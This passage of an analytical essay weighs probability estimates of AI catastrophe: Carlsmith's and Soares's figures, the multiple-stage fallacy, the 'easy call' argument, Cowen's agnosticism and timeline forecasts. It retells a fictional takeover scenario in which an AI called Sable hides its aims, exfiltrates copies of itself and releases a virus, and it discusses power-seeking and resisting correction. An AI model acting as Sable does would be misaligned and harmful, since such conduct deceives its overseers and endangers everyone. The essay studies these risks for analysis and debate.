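The programmer Jeff Kaufman had a personal reason to defend it, because Yudkowsky had singled out his estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work as "ridiculous and egregious." In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that he had used conditional probabilities and had said so in a footnote. He also wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if his estimate had been higher.

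Kaufman admits that people find it very hard to imagine having seen every earlier step succeed. As an example, one reader of Yudkowsky's post noted that Kaufman's figures gave a person only about a 3% chance of being frozen well and staying frozen. If that did happen, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make nearly every later obstacle smaller. Kaufman's first version also had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which he thought was too high and corrected.

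Still, companies routinely use the same method to estimate how many visitors to a website will become customers. They estimate the share who pass each step and multiply the shares, and Kaufman reports that this works much better than guessing the final share directly. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a participant in the Good Judgment Project recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time. However, a website has thousands of visitors, so the company can measure each step and correct its estimates. Forecasters can't do the same for superhuman AI, because they have no past cases of civilisations building it.

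Carlsmith knew about the fallacy when he wrote his report. He replied that a direct guess at the ending has a fault of its own, because it can hide how many things the ending depends on. As a check he compressed his six premises into three and again got about 5%, though he had already spent a long time thinking in terms of the six. Nate Soares then gave his own figures for the shorter version, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

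| Shorter version of the argument, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use | 35% | 95% |
| The dangerous ones take power on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| All three | about 5% | 77% |

Both men multiplied their estimates for the same three steps, so the number of steps can't explain why one total is about 17 times the other. They disagree slightly about timing and far more about how hard safety is and what happens if it fails.

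Other reviewers of Carlsmith's report estimated the probability of each of his premises, and their overall estimates ranged from 65% down to 0.00002%. Reviewers who were pessimistic about one premise tended to be pessimistic about others. Daniel Kokotajlo gave 75% to the premise that safe systems would be hard to build and 95% to the premise that damage would grow into a permanent loss of power. Eli Lifland gave 75% and 80%, Ben Garfinkel 15% and 30%, and David Thorstad 0.1% and 0.5%. Across the reviewers, estimates were positively correlated for 13 of the 15 pairs of premises. The exact count deserves little weight because there were only about a dozen reviewers and some answered differently worded premises.

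But the pattern does affect the total. Nine reviewers gave a plain figure for each of the six premises. Averaging their answers to each premise and then multiplying the averages gives just under 6%. Multiplying each reviewer's six answers and then averaging the nine totals gives about 11%. The second method keeps each reviewer's outlook intact across the premises. A reader who doesn't know whether Kokotajlo or Garfinkel sees the world more accurately should likewise work out a total under each outlook before combining the totals.

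Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to about 44%, but he still put the overall risk at 65%, partly because he worried about the multiple-stage fallacy.

### Ten routes to the same disaster

Counting routes, by contrast, makes disaster look more likely. If a disaster could come about in ten independent ways, each with a 10% chance, the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance of disaster is then about 65%, even though each route is unlikely.

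How likely catastrophe is depends on how the routes are related, as these invented cases show. Each of the ten routes has a 10% chance in every row.

| How the routes are related | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| All ten depend on one condition with a 10% chance, and all happen if it holds | 10% |
| All ten depend on one condition with a 20% chance, and each then has a 50% chance | 20% |
| The routes are independent | 65% |
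| No two can happen together | 100% |

If we know only that there are ten routes to catastrophe at 10% each, the total chance could be anywhere from 10% to 100%, depending on how much the routes overlap. Routes to an AI catastrophe probably share conditions. A list might include an engineered disease, an attack on power grids, a takeover of military drones and the slow capture of governments through persuasion. All four need an AI that is very capable, has aims its makers didn't intend and gets past its makers' precautions. If those conditions have a 15% chance of all being met, adding a fifth route that also needs them can't raise the total above 15%.

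Disjunctive arguments are open to the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who hesitates to give any vivid danger less than 10% will conclude that at least one of ten independent dangers has a 65% chance of happening. If the right figure for each were 3%, the chance would be 26%. A motivated pessimist can also keep adding routes, just as a motivated sceptic can keep adding steps. People are less likely to notice this mistake because they seldom do the sum. They say that the case for disaster "is disjunctive" and leave the listener to assume that the total is high.

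### Everything that has to go right

Soares thinks people have the problem backwards when they assume he is predicting a small and specific disaster. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at more than 90%, because he believes that so many things must go right for humanity to survive. He put them into three groups:

- **The state of the world.** Somebody must have a workable plan for using AI to prevent disaster. A leading organisation must accept the plan and have time to carry it out, and governments must not get in the way.
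- **The technical work.** Researchers must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
- **The organisation that gets there first.** Its managers must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under great pressure. Its staff must notice warning signs, and nobody may leak the technology.

This argument is disjunctive, since any one failure is enough for disaster, which means that survival depends on meeting every requirement. Every disjunctive argument can be restated as a conjunctive one in this way, and the three mistakes can then make survival look too unlikely. Fifteen requirements at 80% each give survival a 3.5% chance, which is as suspect as Silver's 2%. Some of the requirements may also be unnecessary. Soares grants that a good enough technical solution might make up for poor cooperation between countries, and that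 people might avoid the whole problem by learning to copy human brains into computers first.

He anticipated this objection and agrees that his requirements are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competent humanity is. If humanity can solve one of these problems, it can probably solve others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product. He writes that no matter how many problems he lists, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He thinks that chance is small, and points to the American government's response to Covid, which included banning private tests for the virus.

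This is a good answer to the charge of bad arithmetic, but it means the list adds little to the estimate. If a reader thought humanity had a 30% chance of handling AI competently, and that a competent world would survive, she would have to put survival at 30% or more, however long the list was. Soares's figure of more than 90% for ruin therefore depends mainly on one judgement about institutions. The response to Covid is fair evidence for that judgement, although the same governments helped to pay for vaccines that arrived within a year.

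The choice between steps and routes also affects what sounds presumptuous. In the discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, observed that a 5% risk of disaster by 2070 amounts to 95% confidence that there won't be one, which seemed to him like a lot of confidence. But 5% seems alarmist to someone who starts from the normality story. Since neither wording is a neutral starting point, a careful reader can estimate both the chance of disaster and the chance of avoiding it. If the two don't add up to 100%, she can look for the step where her attitude changed.

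### An uncertain path with a certain ending

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares pose a more serious challenge to anyone who holds a wide view. They agree that predicting the course of events is a "hard call" that nobody can make, but they think the ending is an "easy call". If anyone builds superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, they argue, everyone will die. They compare this to an ice cube in a glass of hot water, which everybody knows will melt even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go.

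The middle part of the book illustrates this with a story about a company that trains an AI called Sable. Sable hides its aims, gets copies of itself out of the company's control, and gathers money and human helpers. Later it releases a virus that causes cancer, and people rely on AI for treatment until Sable no longer needs them.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't present this as a forecast. In *One Extinction Scenario*, a page on the book's website, they explain that each of their choices may seem plausible by itself, but only a few of them together make the whole path very unlikely. Where they could, they gave the story several options at a single point, to illustrate that none leads anywhere good. Marcus's multiplication therefore doesn't refute their argument, because they could accept 4 in 100 billion for the story of Sable and still be nearly certain of the ending.

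The argument is valid in form. The probability of an ending is the probability of each path multiplied by the chance that it ends that way, added up over all the paths:

P(ending) = P(path 1) × P(ending given path 1) + P(path 2) × P(ending given path 2) + …

If catastrophe is 99% likely on every path, it is 99% likely overall, however uncertain we are about the path. But the overall chance is that high only if the chance is about 99% on almost every path. Suppose there are 100 equally likely paths, and the chance of catastrophe is 99% on 60 of them, 50% on 25 and 5% on 15. The overall chance is then about 73%. That is a terrible risk, but the outcome is hard to predict with confidence because it now depends on which path we take.

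#### What the paths would need to share

Many paths end in the same place when some force acts on all of them. For the ice cube, that force is heat, and we know heat melts ice because people have tested it countless times. A chess game between a grandmaster and a beginner is a closer comparison. Nobody can predict the moves, but the grandmaster adapts to whatever the beginner tries and so wins almost every game.

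For AI, the force would be a system that adapts in the same way when people try to stop it. Carlsmith describes the mechanism. Power helps with almost any goal, so a system that plans well and has the wrong goal has a reason to seek power and to resist correction. Nuclear contamination spreads, he notes, but it doesn't try to avoid the people cleaning it up. For this to make the ending an easy call, four things have to be true on nearly every path:

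- Today's methods give very capable systems aims that are incompatible with human survival.
- Those systems become able to defeat everyone who opposes them, including people using other AI.
- Nothing that people learn or do along the way prevents either of these.
- The systems then kill everyone, and don't merely take power or strike a bargain.

Building superintelligence is part of the condition, and governments might stop companies from building it. A person could therefore accept all four points and still be very unsure what will happen.

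Carlsmith accepts that the force exists, yet he gave 40% to the premise that safe systems are much harder to build and another 40% to the premise that the damage grows until humanity permanently loses power. He thinks that selecting strongly against power-seeking during training might help a lot, that tests would probably reveal many problems, and that companies have ordinary commercial reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect these defences to fail together. A reader who finds Carlsmith's doubts reasonable has to apply them to many of the paths, so the total probability of catastrophe can't be close to 100%.

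### Objections to the easy call

Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs with AI and so has a stake in the argument, objects in its essay "Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom" that nothing we could observe would count against the book's claim. The book predicts an ending but no particular path to it, so few events before the end could prove it wrong. Misbehavior by today's AI would fit the story, but so would good behavior, because a cunning system would behave well until it was strong enough not to.

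The objection has some force, but a claim can be true even if nobody can safely test the whole of it. An engineer who warns that a bridge will fall under its first train can't prove it by sending a train across, but she can test the steel. Researchers can likewise test parts of the easy call, for example by checking whether training produces goals that nobody intended. Soares has also named two things that would change his mind, though he expects neither. One is humanity becoming much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. The other, from his exchange with Carlsmith, is a way for AI to design extremely advanced technology by a narrow routine, without general planning.

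Mechanize's point weakens the comparison with ice. We are certain about the ice because thermodynamics has passed so many tests, and no theory of superintelligent behaviour has passed any test of that kind. An outsider can take the argument seriously without being as confident in its conclusion as we are about the ice.

#### Gradual progress

Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, complained in her review that the book relies on an abrupt leap in AI ability without properly arguing for one. If AI improves gradually, engineers can find faults in weak systems and apply the lessons to slightly stronger ones.

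Defenders of the easy call reply that it doesn't matter whether AI takes a day or ten years to go from being unable to defeat humanity to being able to. Methods that worked before AI had that ability have to work on the first try once it does, because a failure would leave nobody to correct the mistake.

This shows that gradual progress doesn't remove the danger, but it doesn't show that the first try will probably fail. Engineers build submarines on land, and most submarines work under water. A pessimist couldn't prove the first try will probably fail by listing 24 differences between the last safe system and the first dangerous one, giving engineers a 95% chance of handling each, and multiplying to get a 29% chance of handling them all. The same figures turned a 90% claim into a 29% one, and they are just as untrustworthy here, because engineers who understood the first 20 differences would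 be more likely to understand the rest. The point of no return can also move. An AI that could overpower the defences of 2027 might fail against those of 2032 if people use the time to improve them.

The pessimist still has a good point that companies would have far fewer safe attempts at fixing a system that could take over a country than at fixing an image generator. Early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and companies could keep correcting them because a bad picture hurts nobody.

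#### From wrong aims to everyone's death

When Soares's list appeared in 2022, the physicist titotal, who later criticized AI 2027's timelines model, pointed out that it was missing a premise. Soares had assumed that an early AI with the wrong aims would defeat humanity. Titotal thinks such a defeat is quite unlikely, and adds that an AI could do things we don't want without causing our extinction.

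Bensinger replied that human intelligence is a low bar, since evolution never selected people for science and most of us can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in our heads. He cited the board game Go, where only about a year passed between the first time an AI beat a professional and the last time a professional beat the best AI. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that an AI that can do science might surpass people because of its speed, its ability at mathematics or some other advantage, and that any one of these could be enough.

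These are good reasons to expect that AI can surpass us in ability, and the progress of the past two years supports them, but they are weaker reasons to expect that it would win a conflict. A Go program can play itself millions of times in a few days under fixed rules. A system planning to take over the world would get little practice, would depend at first on power stations that people run, and might face other AI systems working for its opponents. Soares thinks advanced biology or nanotechnology would remove these obstacles. Carlsmith answered that without such technologies, or a nearly unlimited ability to hack computers, it is harder to describe how a takeover would happen, though he allowed that nobody may have thought of the most dangerous methods yet.

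A reader can assign a probability to the claim that the shared force dominates almost every path, instead of accepting or dismissing the easy call outright. Suppose she thinks the claim is 40% likely to be true. If anyone builds superintelligence, she puts the risk of catastrophe at 95% if the claim is true and 15% if it is false. Her total risk is then 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 15%, or 47%. If she became 60% sure of the claim, the total would rise to 63%, and if she fell to 10%, it would drop to 23%. Adding ten more steps to the story of Sable, or ten more weapons, wouldn't change any of these figures.

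## Does not knowing mean that things will probably turn out fine?

We have little evidence for judging how likely the easy call is to be correct. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, who had all thought about the subject, gave overall estimates of the risk that differed by a factor of more than a million. A danger that nobody can estimate may still deserve a lot of worry.

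### Nobody foresaw what the printing press would do

In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that nobody is good at predicting the medium- or long-term effects of a radical new technology. People who saw the first printing presses didn't foresee that printing would help bring about the scientific revolution or spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and people at the start of the fossil fuel era did no better. Cowen thinks AI is a change of this kind and recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. He therefore treats the destruction of humanity as one distant possibility among many.

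He also has a reason to distrust pessimists. Destroying is easier than creating, so it is easier to describe how the world might end than how millions of people might adapt and keep it from ending. The longer someone argues about the future from imagination alone, the more pessimistic she will therefore become, whatever the truth is. This fits the evidence that people judge events more likely when they can easily imagine them.

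Cowen still supports research on alignment and has funded some of it. He expects critics to ask whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land safely, and he answers that nobody has the option of staying on the ground. Most living Americans have known only American dominance and slow technological change, and he thinks that period is ending anyway. He argues that they must choose between uncertain futures, and that the ones with AI at least offer immense benefits. He still held this view in 2026, when he wrote in The Free Press that "not much" could stop or significantly slow AI.

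### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He reduced the argument to the claim that because we have no idea how this will go, it will be fine. He called this the safe uncertainty fallacy, and said people had long made the same mistake about timelines by assuming that AI was far off because they didn't know when it would arrive.

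His main example is a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, and that uncertainty wouldn't reassure anyone.

Alexander looked for a missing step that would lead from uncertainty to safety. He suggested that Cowen might mean extinction is only one of many possible outcomes, but nothing guarantees that those outcomes are equally likely. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders who need uranium, or they might have died long ago. Someone who treats 99 harmless possibilities and one deadly one as equally likely would put the danger at 1%, and could get it below 0.5% just by adding enough harmless possibilities to the list.

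Or perhaps Cowen means we should assume a danger doesn't exist until somebody proves it does. Alexander compares this to the doctors who said early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence that the virus spread between people. Nobody had done the studies yet, so there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

Alexander is right that uncertainty alone doesn't make a danger small. Cowen never says what he means by a "distant possibility", which could be 1% or 33%, and those figures would justify very different policies. He is also selectively agnostic. In the same post he predicts that AI can help with other threats to humanity and may prolong American dominance, which are also forecasts about the longer-term effects of a radical technology.

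He is still right that any one detailed story deserves little credence, and his doubts apply most strongly to people who are 99% sure of an outcome. He is also right that we have to compare AI with realistic alternatives. If slowing down would let a more reckless country get ahead, we have to count that danger too. But this comparison requires judging how likely each danger is, which he says nobody can do.

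His suspicion of pessimists has some independent support. Ben Garfinkel, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, has observed that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about those that are hardest to analyse. A person who first hears of such a risk might reasonably give it a probability of about 10%. If somebody could then settle the question, nine times out of ten she would learn that there was no threat. If nobody can settle it, her estimate stays at 10%, and the risk remains among those she worries about most. But she has no reason to lower her estimate in advance, because the 10% already accounts for the nine-in-ten chance that there is no threat.

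More recently, Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI to turn their fears into predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that the investment advice he had received from such people was mostly optimistic, and that "buy Nvidia" had paid off well. Someone can, without contradiction, expect AI to make shareholders rich for years before it becomes dangerous. A bet on extinction also can't pay, because nobody would be alive to collect the money.

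### Why ignorance doesn't mean 50%

Alexander also claimed in his reply that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. His example was a question in made-up words, "are bloxors greeblic?" The claim relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns each of n possible outcomes a probability of 1/n when there is no reason to favour any of them.

The principle works for dice because we know the six faces are alike. When applied to AI, the principle gives an answer that depends on how somebody happens to divide up the possible futures.

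| How she lists the outcomes | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 50% |
| Catastrophe; lasting prosperity; mass unemployment; AI progress stalls | 25% |
| Catastrophe through disease; through war; through gradual loss of control; no catastrophe | 75% |
| Catastrophe; 99 harmless outcomes | 1% |

She has learned nothing about AI between one row and the next. Giving every uncertain claim 50% doesn't help either, because the four outcomes in the second row would then add up to 200%.

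The problem arises even without a list. Suppose she knows only that transformative AI will take between 1 and 20 years. If she spreads her credence evenly over that range, she gets even odds of arrival within 10.5 years. But she is just as ignorant about the speed of progress, which could be anywhere from 5% to 100% of the required work per year. If she instead spreads her credence evenly over those speeds, the midpoint is 52.5% per year, which gives even odds of arrival within about 1.9 years.

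The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* calls the 50% default "insane". Alexander had already qualified it in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), where he wrote that 50% is right only for someone with zero knowledge, and that nobody is in that position with AI. We know that most technologies don't destroy the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. The default then hardly matters, because any real estimate has to start from what we know.

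### Which past cases count?

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a group of past cases they consider similar enough to the new one. But AI fits into several classes, which lead to very different forecasts.

If we class AI as a new technology, the record of past technologies is comforting. Alexander imagines someone counting a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, none of which killed everyone. But this doesn't show that the risk per invention is zero. If each invention had carried a 1% risk of ending humanity, we would still have had a 37% chance of surviving all hundred (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 3% each, the chance falls to about 5%. The record therefore seems to be evidence against risks of 3% or more. Even that evidence may be weaker than it looks, because anyone alive to do the counting would find that no invention had killed everyone, whatever the risk had been.

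If AI is more like a new species, the record looks terrible. Alexander says that more intelligent species have succeeded earlier human-like ones about a dozen times and wiped them out every time. He gives no source, and the count is doubtful. A species can also disappear because the climate changes or because it gradually evolves into the next one. And people choose how to train an AI and can test it before they use it, whereas no earlier species designed its successor.

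A third class consists of past predictions of doom. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, each of which many people expected to destroy civilisation, though none has. It argues that the number of such fears, and the similar ways they spread, suggest a common social pattern. If people keep producing these fears whether or not the danger is real, widespread fear of AI is weak evidence about the risk. But the failed predictions don't show that the next warning is false, and the paper accepts that each warning has its own reasoning, which people should evaluate separately. Some of the warnings also remain untested, because decades without a nuclear war don't show whether one would destroy civilisation.

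Alexander borrows the term "reference class tennis" for the resulting exchange, in which each side answers one reference class with another. Mixing the classes doesn't settle the dispute, because the estimate then depends on the weight given to each. Suppose a reader takes the risk to be 0% if AI is like other inventions and 100% if it is like a successor species. Her estimate is 10% if she gives the second comparison a weight of 10%, and 40% if she gives it a weight of 40%. To choose the weight, she has to return to the original questions of whether AI systems will pursue aims of their own and whether people could stop them.

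### The case against giving a number

Some critics think nobody should use such estimates in politics. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

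- **Past cases.** Car insurers have data on thousands of similar drivers. Tetlock has shown that even an event as unusual as Greece leaving the euro belongs to broader classes, such as failed negotiations. Narayanan and Kapoor think that extinction from AI is far more unusual than that.
- **Theory.** Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, which lets them estimate how often large ones happen, and physics helps them work out what size would be catastrophic. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop.
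- **Judgement.** This leaves numbers that rest on a forecaster's intuition, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance, and the median specialist forecaster gave it 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't tell from forecasters' track records who exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters judging separate sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same, except that she says 1% whenever the true probability is lower, so she is wrong about only one event in a hundred or so. On the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, the better forecaster's average advantage is about 0.01², or 0.0001. Luck can easily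 hide a gap that small. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably who was better, or about a trillion with the Brier score, another common measure.

They conclude that the fault is undetectable, which is too strong. Their test is so slow partly because nearly all the events in it are ordinary. Suppose the second forecaster instead gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated dangers whose true probability was one in a million. Almost certainly none would happen, whereas if her 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). A few hundred rare events can therefore expose a large exaggeration. But nobody has a few hundred events that resemble the extinction of humanity by AI, so the obstacle is still the missing reference class.

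Their other main argument is that, in a liberal democracy, the state can't legitimately restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that a made-up number doesn't make a belief less controversial. They add that weak numbers are dangerous when billions of lives are at risk, because even an unsupported estimate of 1% could seem to justify halting AI development. Cowen holds a similar view. According to *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he thinks people who worry about AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state more power over a risk that is far from certain.

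Governments should have to explain why they restrict people, but who must justify a law doesn't affect how large the danger is. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten calls confusing these two questions "null hypothesis football", because one side can assume the risk is zero until someone proves otherwise, while the other assumes the technology is dangerous until someone proves it safe.

People still often object to putting numbers on the danger from AI, but some of them take the danger itself seriously. *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, published by Talking Points Memo in September 2026, accuses AI researchers of assigning probabilities to things they have no framework for estimating, but it also argues against dismissing their warnings.

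### Deciding without a number

A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose a safety rule costs C, a catastrophe would cost L, and the rule would prevent a fraction r of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. If p is the probability of catastrophe without the rule, the rule is worth its cost when:

p × r × L > C, or p > C / (r × L)

A minister who rejects the rule because the danger is too remote is acting as though p is below this threshold, even if she never mentions a figure. Her decision doesn't show how far below. A minister who thinks the state has no right to impose the rule might reject it even if she thought p was above the threshold.

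Narayanan and Kapoor also forecast implicitly when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) asks by how much. Aryeh Englander raised a similar objection in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. If forecasts of this risk are so unreliable, he asked, how can they be confident that restrictions would increase it?

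Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, also thinks that numbers help people see where they disagree. On 28 January 2022, President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility". On 9 February, Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". A reader couldn't easily tell from such statements whether the danger was growing. The combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% on the day Biden spoke and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. One success doesn't show that forecasts of extinction are accurate, but it shows how much information a phrase like "distinct possibility" can leave out.

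It is also easier to see when someone has changed their mind. In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* (2026), Shapira could ask the economist Noah Smith why he had raised his estimate of the risk from AI tenfold.

Using numbers can make mistakes visible, even in an argument for using them. Hickman imagines a sceptic who sees a one-in-a-million chance of an AI catastrophe and a 1% chance of a huge AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, she suggests, the sceptic might raise his estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. That would be inconsistent, because the chance of an attack followed by a catastrophe can't exceed the chance of a catastrophe. Since he gave the attack a 1% chance, it can raise his estimate at most 100-fold, to one in ten thousand. If he had said only that catastrophe was "very unlikely" and that an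 attack would make him "more worried", nobody could have caught the error.

None of this makes the figures reliable. Alexander says that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than those about a Mars landing or an impeachment, and his own estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity fell from 33% in 2023 to 20% in 2024. Someone can use a number to show other people what she thinks, but they still need to ask for her reasons.

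### Using a range

Someone who finds a single figure too precise and "nobody knows" too vague can give a range. Narayanan and Kapoor come closer to this when they recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk is negligible. Hickman asks which range they mean, and Englander adds that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

Suppose a government can only narrow the risk of catastrophe to between 1% and 30%. It values the loss from a catastrophe at 10,000 units and is considering two policies. A law that makes AI companies report serious incidents and rehearse shutting their systems down would cost 5 units and prevent a tenth of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. A long halt to the training of larger models would cost 500 units, mostly in delayed benefits, and prevent half of those catastrophes.

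| Risk without either policy | Expected benefit of the reporting law (cost 5) | Expected benefit of the halt (cost 500) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 50 |
| 10% | 100 | 500 |
| 30% | 300 | 1,500 |

The reporting law is worthwhile at any risk above 0.5%, which includes the whole range of 1–30%, so the government can pass it without settling on a figure. The halt is worthwhile only above 10%, so it is a bad choice at the low end of the range and a very good one at the high end. More research on the size of the risk would help with this decision if it could show whether the risk is above or below 10%. Narrowing the range to 2–8% would settle the matter, but narrowing it to 5–20% would not, because the risk could still be on either side of 10%.

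The range needs to be justified as much as a single number does. If 0.1% is also credible, the reporting law might bring only 1 unit of benefit for its cost of 5, so it would no longer be clear whether to pass it. The decisions also depend on how bad extinction would be. People who count all the future generations it would prevent will put the loss far above 10,000 units, in which case even the halt might be worth its cost at 1%.

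Bates and Alexander differ on whether a range adds anything to a single probability. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculated an average risk of about 1.6%, but he preferred to show the whole spread of possible risk levels because averages mislead when the inputs could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Alexander thinks a single probability is enough. He gives a 50% chance of heads both to a fair coin and to a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction, because a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much someone knows.

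For a single decision, Alexander has a point. If the government thinks 1% and 30% are equally likely to be the right figure, its overall probability is 15.5%, and by its own calculation it should choose the halt. The range leaves the decision open only if the government can't justify any particular weights for the figures in it. It then needs another way to choose, such as picking a policy with acceptable results whether the right figure is 1% or 30%.

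## How wide should expectations about timing and outcome be?

A government that puts the risk of catastrophe between 1% and 30% may have set the range too narrow, so that events could easily surprise it, or too wide, so that the range is little help with decisions. Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive can go wrong in the same two ways.

### Ord's case for a wide distribution

In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. One of his reasons is that informed people keep disagreeing. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to believe that nearly all the equally informed people whose estimates fall outside it are wrong. Ord thinks they can't justify this belief, because when two equally good judges disagree, each turns out to have the clearer view about half the time. The people who disagree about AI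 also come from different fields, and nobody is in a good position to check all of their knowledge.

His other reason is that many of these people hold wide distributions themselves. When Ord wrote, in March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. He gave 28% to the current American presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. Ord's own median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100 years.

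Other forecasts he collected are just as wide. In a set of estimates that Epoch AI summarised in 2023, every 80% interval covers at least 50 years. A survey of thousands of AI researchers produced combined intervals that stretch from years to centuries.

Ord's second reason seems stronger. A reader can doubt whether two forecasters are equally well informed, but if she trusts Kokotajlo's judgement about 2028, she should also accept his 10% chance of arrival after 2050. Still, two people can both make broad forecasts and disagree a lot. Kokotajlo gave at least even odds of arrival by the end of 2030, while Ord gives about a one in five chance of arrival in the next five years.

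Part of that gap arises because they are forecasting different events. Kokotajlo is forecasting AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, while Ord is forecasting transformative AI, which has to be capable of changing civilisation. An AI could meet Kokotajlo's definition and still take years to meet Ord's.

### Dates for different events

Other estimates from 2026 differ even more in what they count as arrival. The table draws on the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the November update by Lifland and colleagues, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on a regular survey of AI experts. It also includes the forecasting site Metaculus and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whose latest view appears in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level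 AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

| Forecaster, and month in 2026 | What has to happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April | An AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April | The same | Median mid-2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
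| Metaculus, July | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a set of tests including a conversation and a school maths exam | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | General AI, which passes harder tests and can also put together a model car | October 2032 |
| Hassabis, October | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | A company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human AI researchers working without it | Probably 2027 |
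| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

The two Metaculus dates come from the same site but are four years apart, so changing the definition can matter as much as changing the forecaster. The November estimates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so they are earlier than a forecast that allows for a slowdown would be.

The expert panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Someone who held both views would give arrival by 2050 a probability of 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, rather than 50%. The panel's lower quartile was 2039, so the same person would give arrival by then a probability of about 20%.

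Also, the experts forecast when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, not when it will exist. People's expectations of what their colleagues will say can differ from their own beliefs. The same institute misreported the answers to an earlier question of this kind and corrected the mistake after readers complained, according to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

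The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions, and an AI could take over AI research in 2027 long before it could do the work of every lawyer and accountant. But they also differ on similar levels of capability. Lifland's team gives a 35–65% chance that AI will do nearly all of that legal and accounting work before 2028, while the expert panel's figures imply only about a 20% chance of a broadly similar level by 2039. The panel answered before METR published its findings about Anthropic, but one report is unlikely to close so large a gap.

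Some researchers think AI already matches a well-trained person across a broad range of intellectual tasks, while others think it never will. In early October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed a small sample of 103 people who had published on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% said such AI exists, 24% expected it within two years, 19% expected it in three to five years and 4% said nobody can build it.

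### How far apart people are on outcomes

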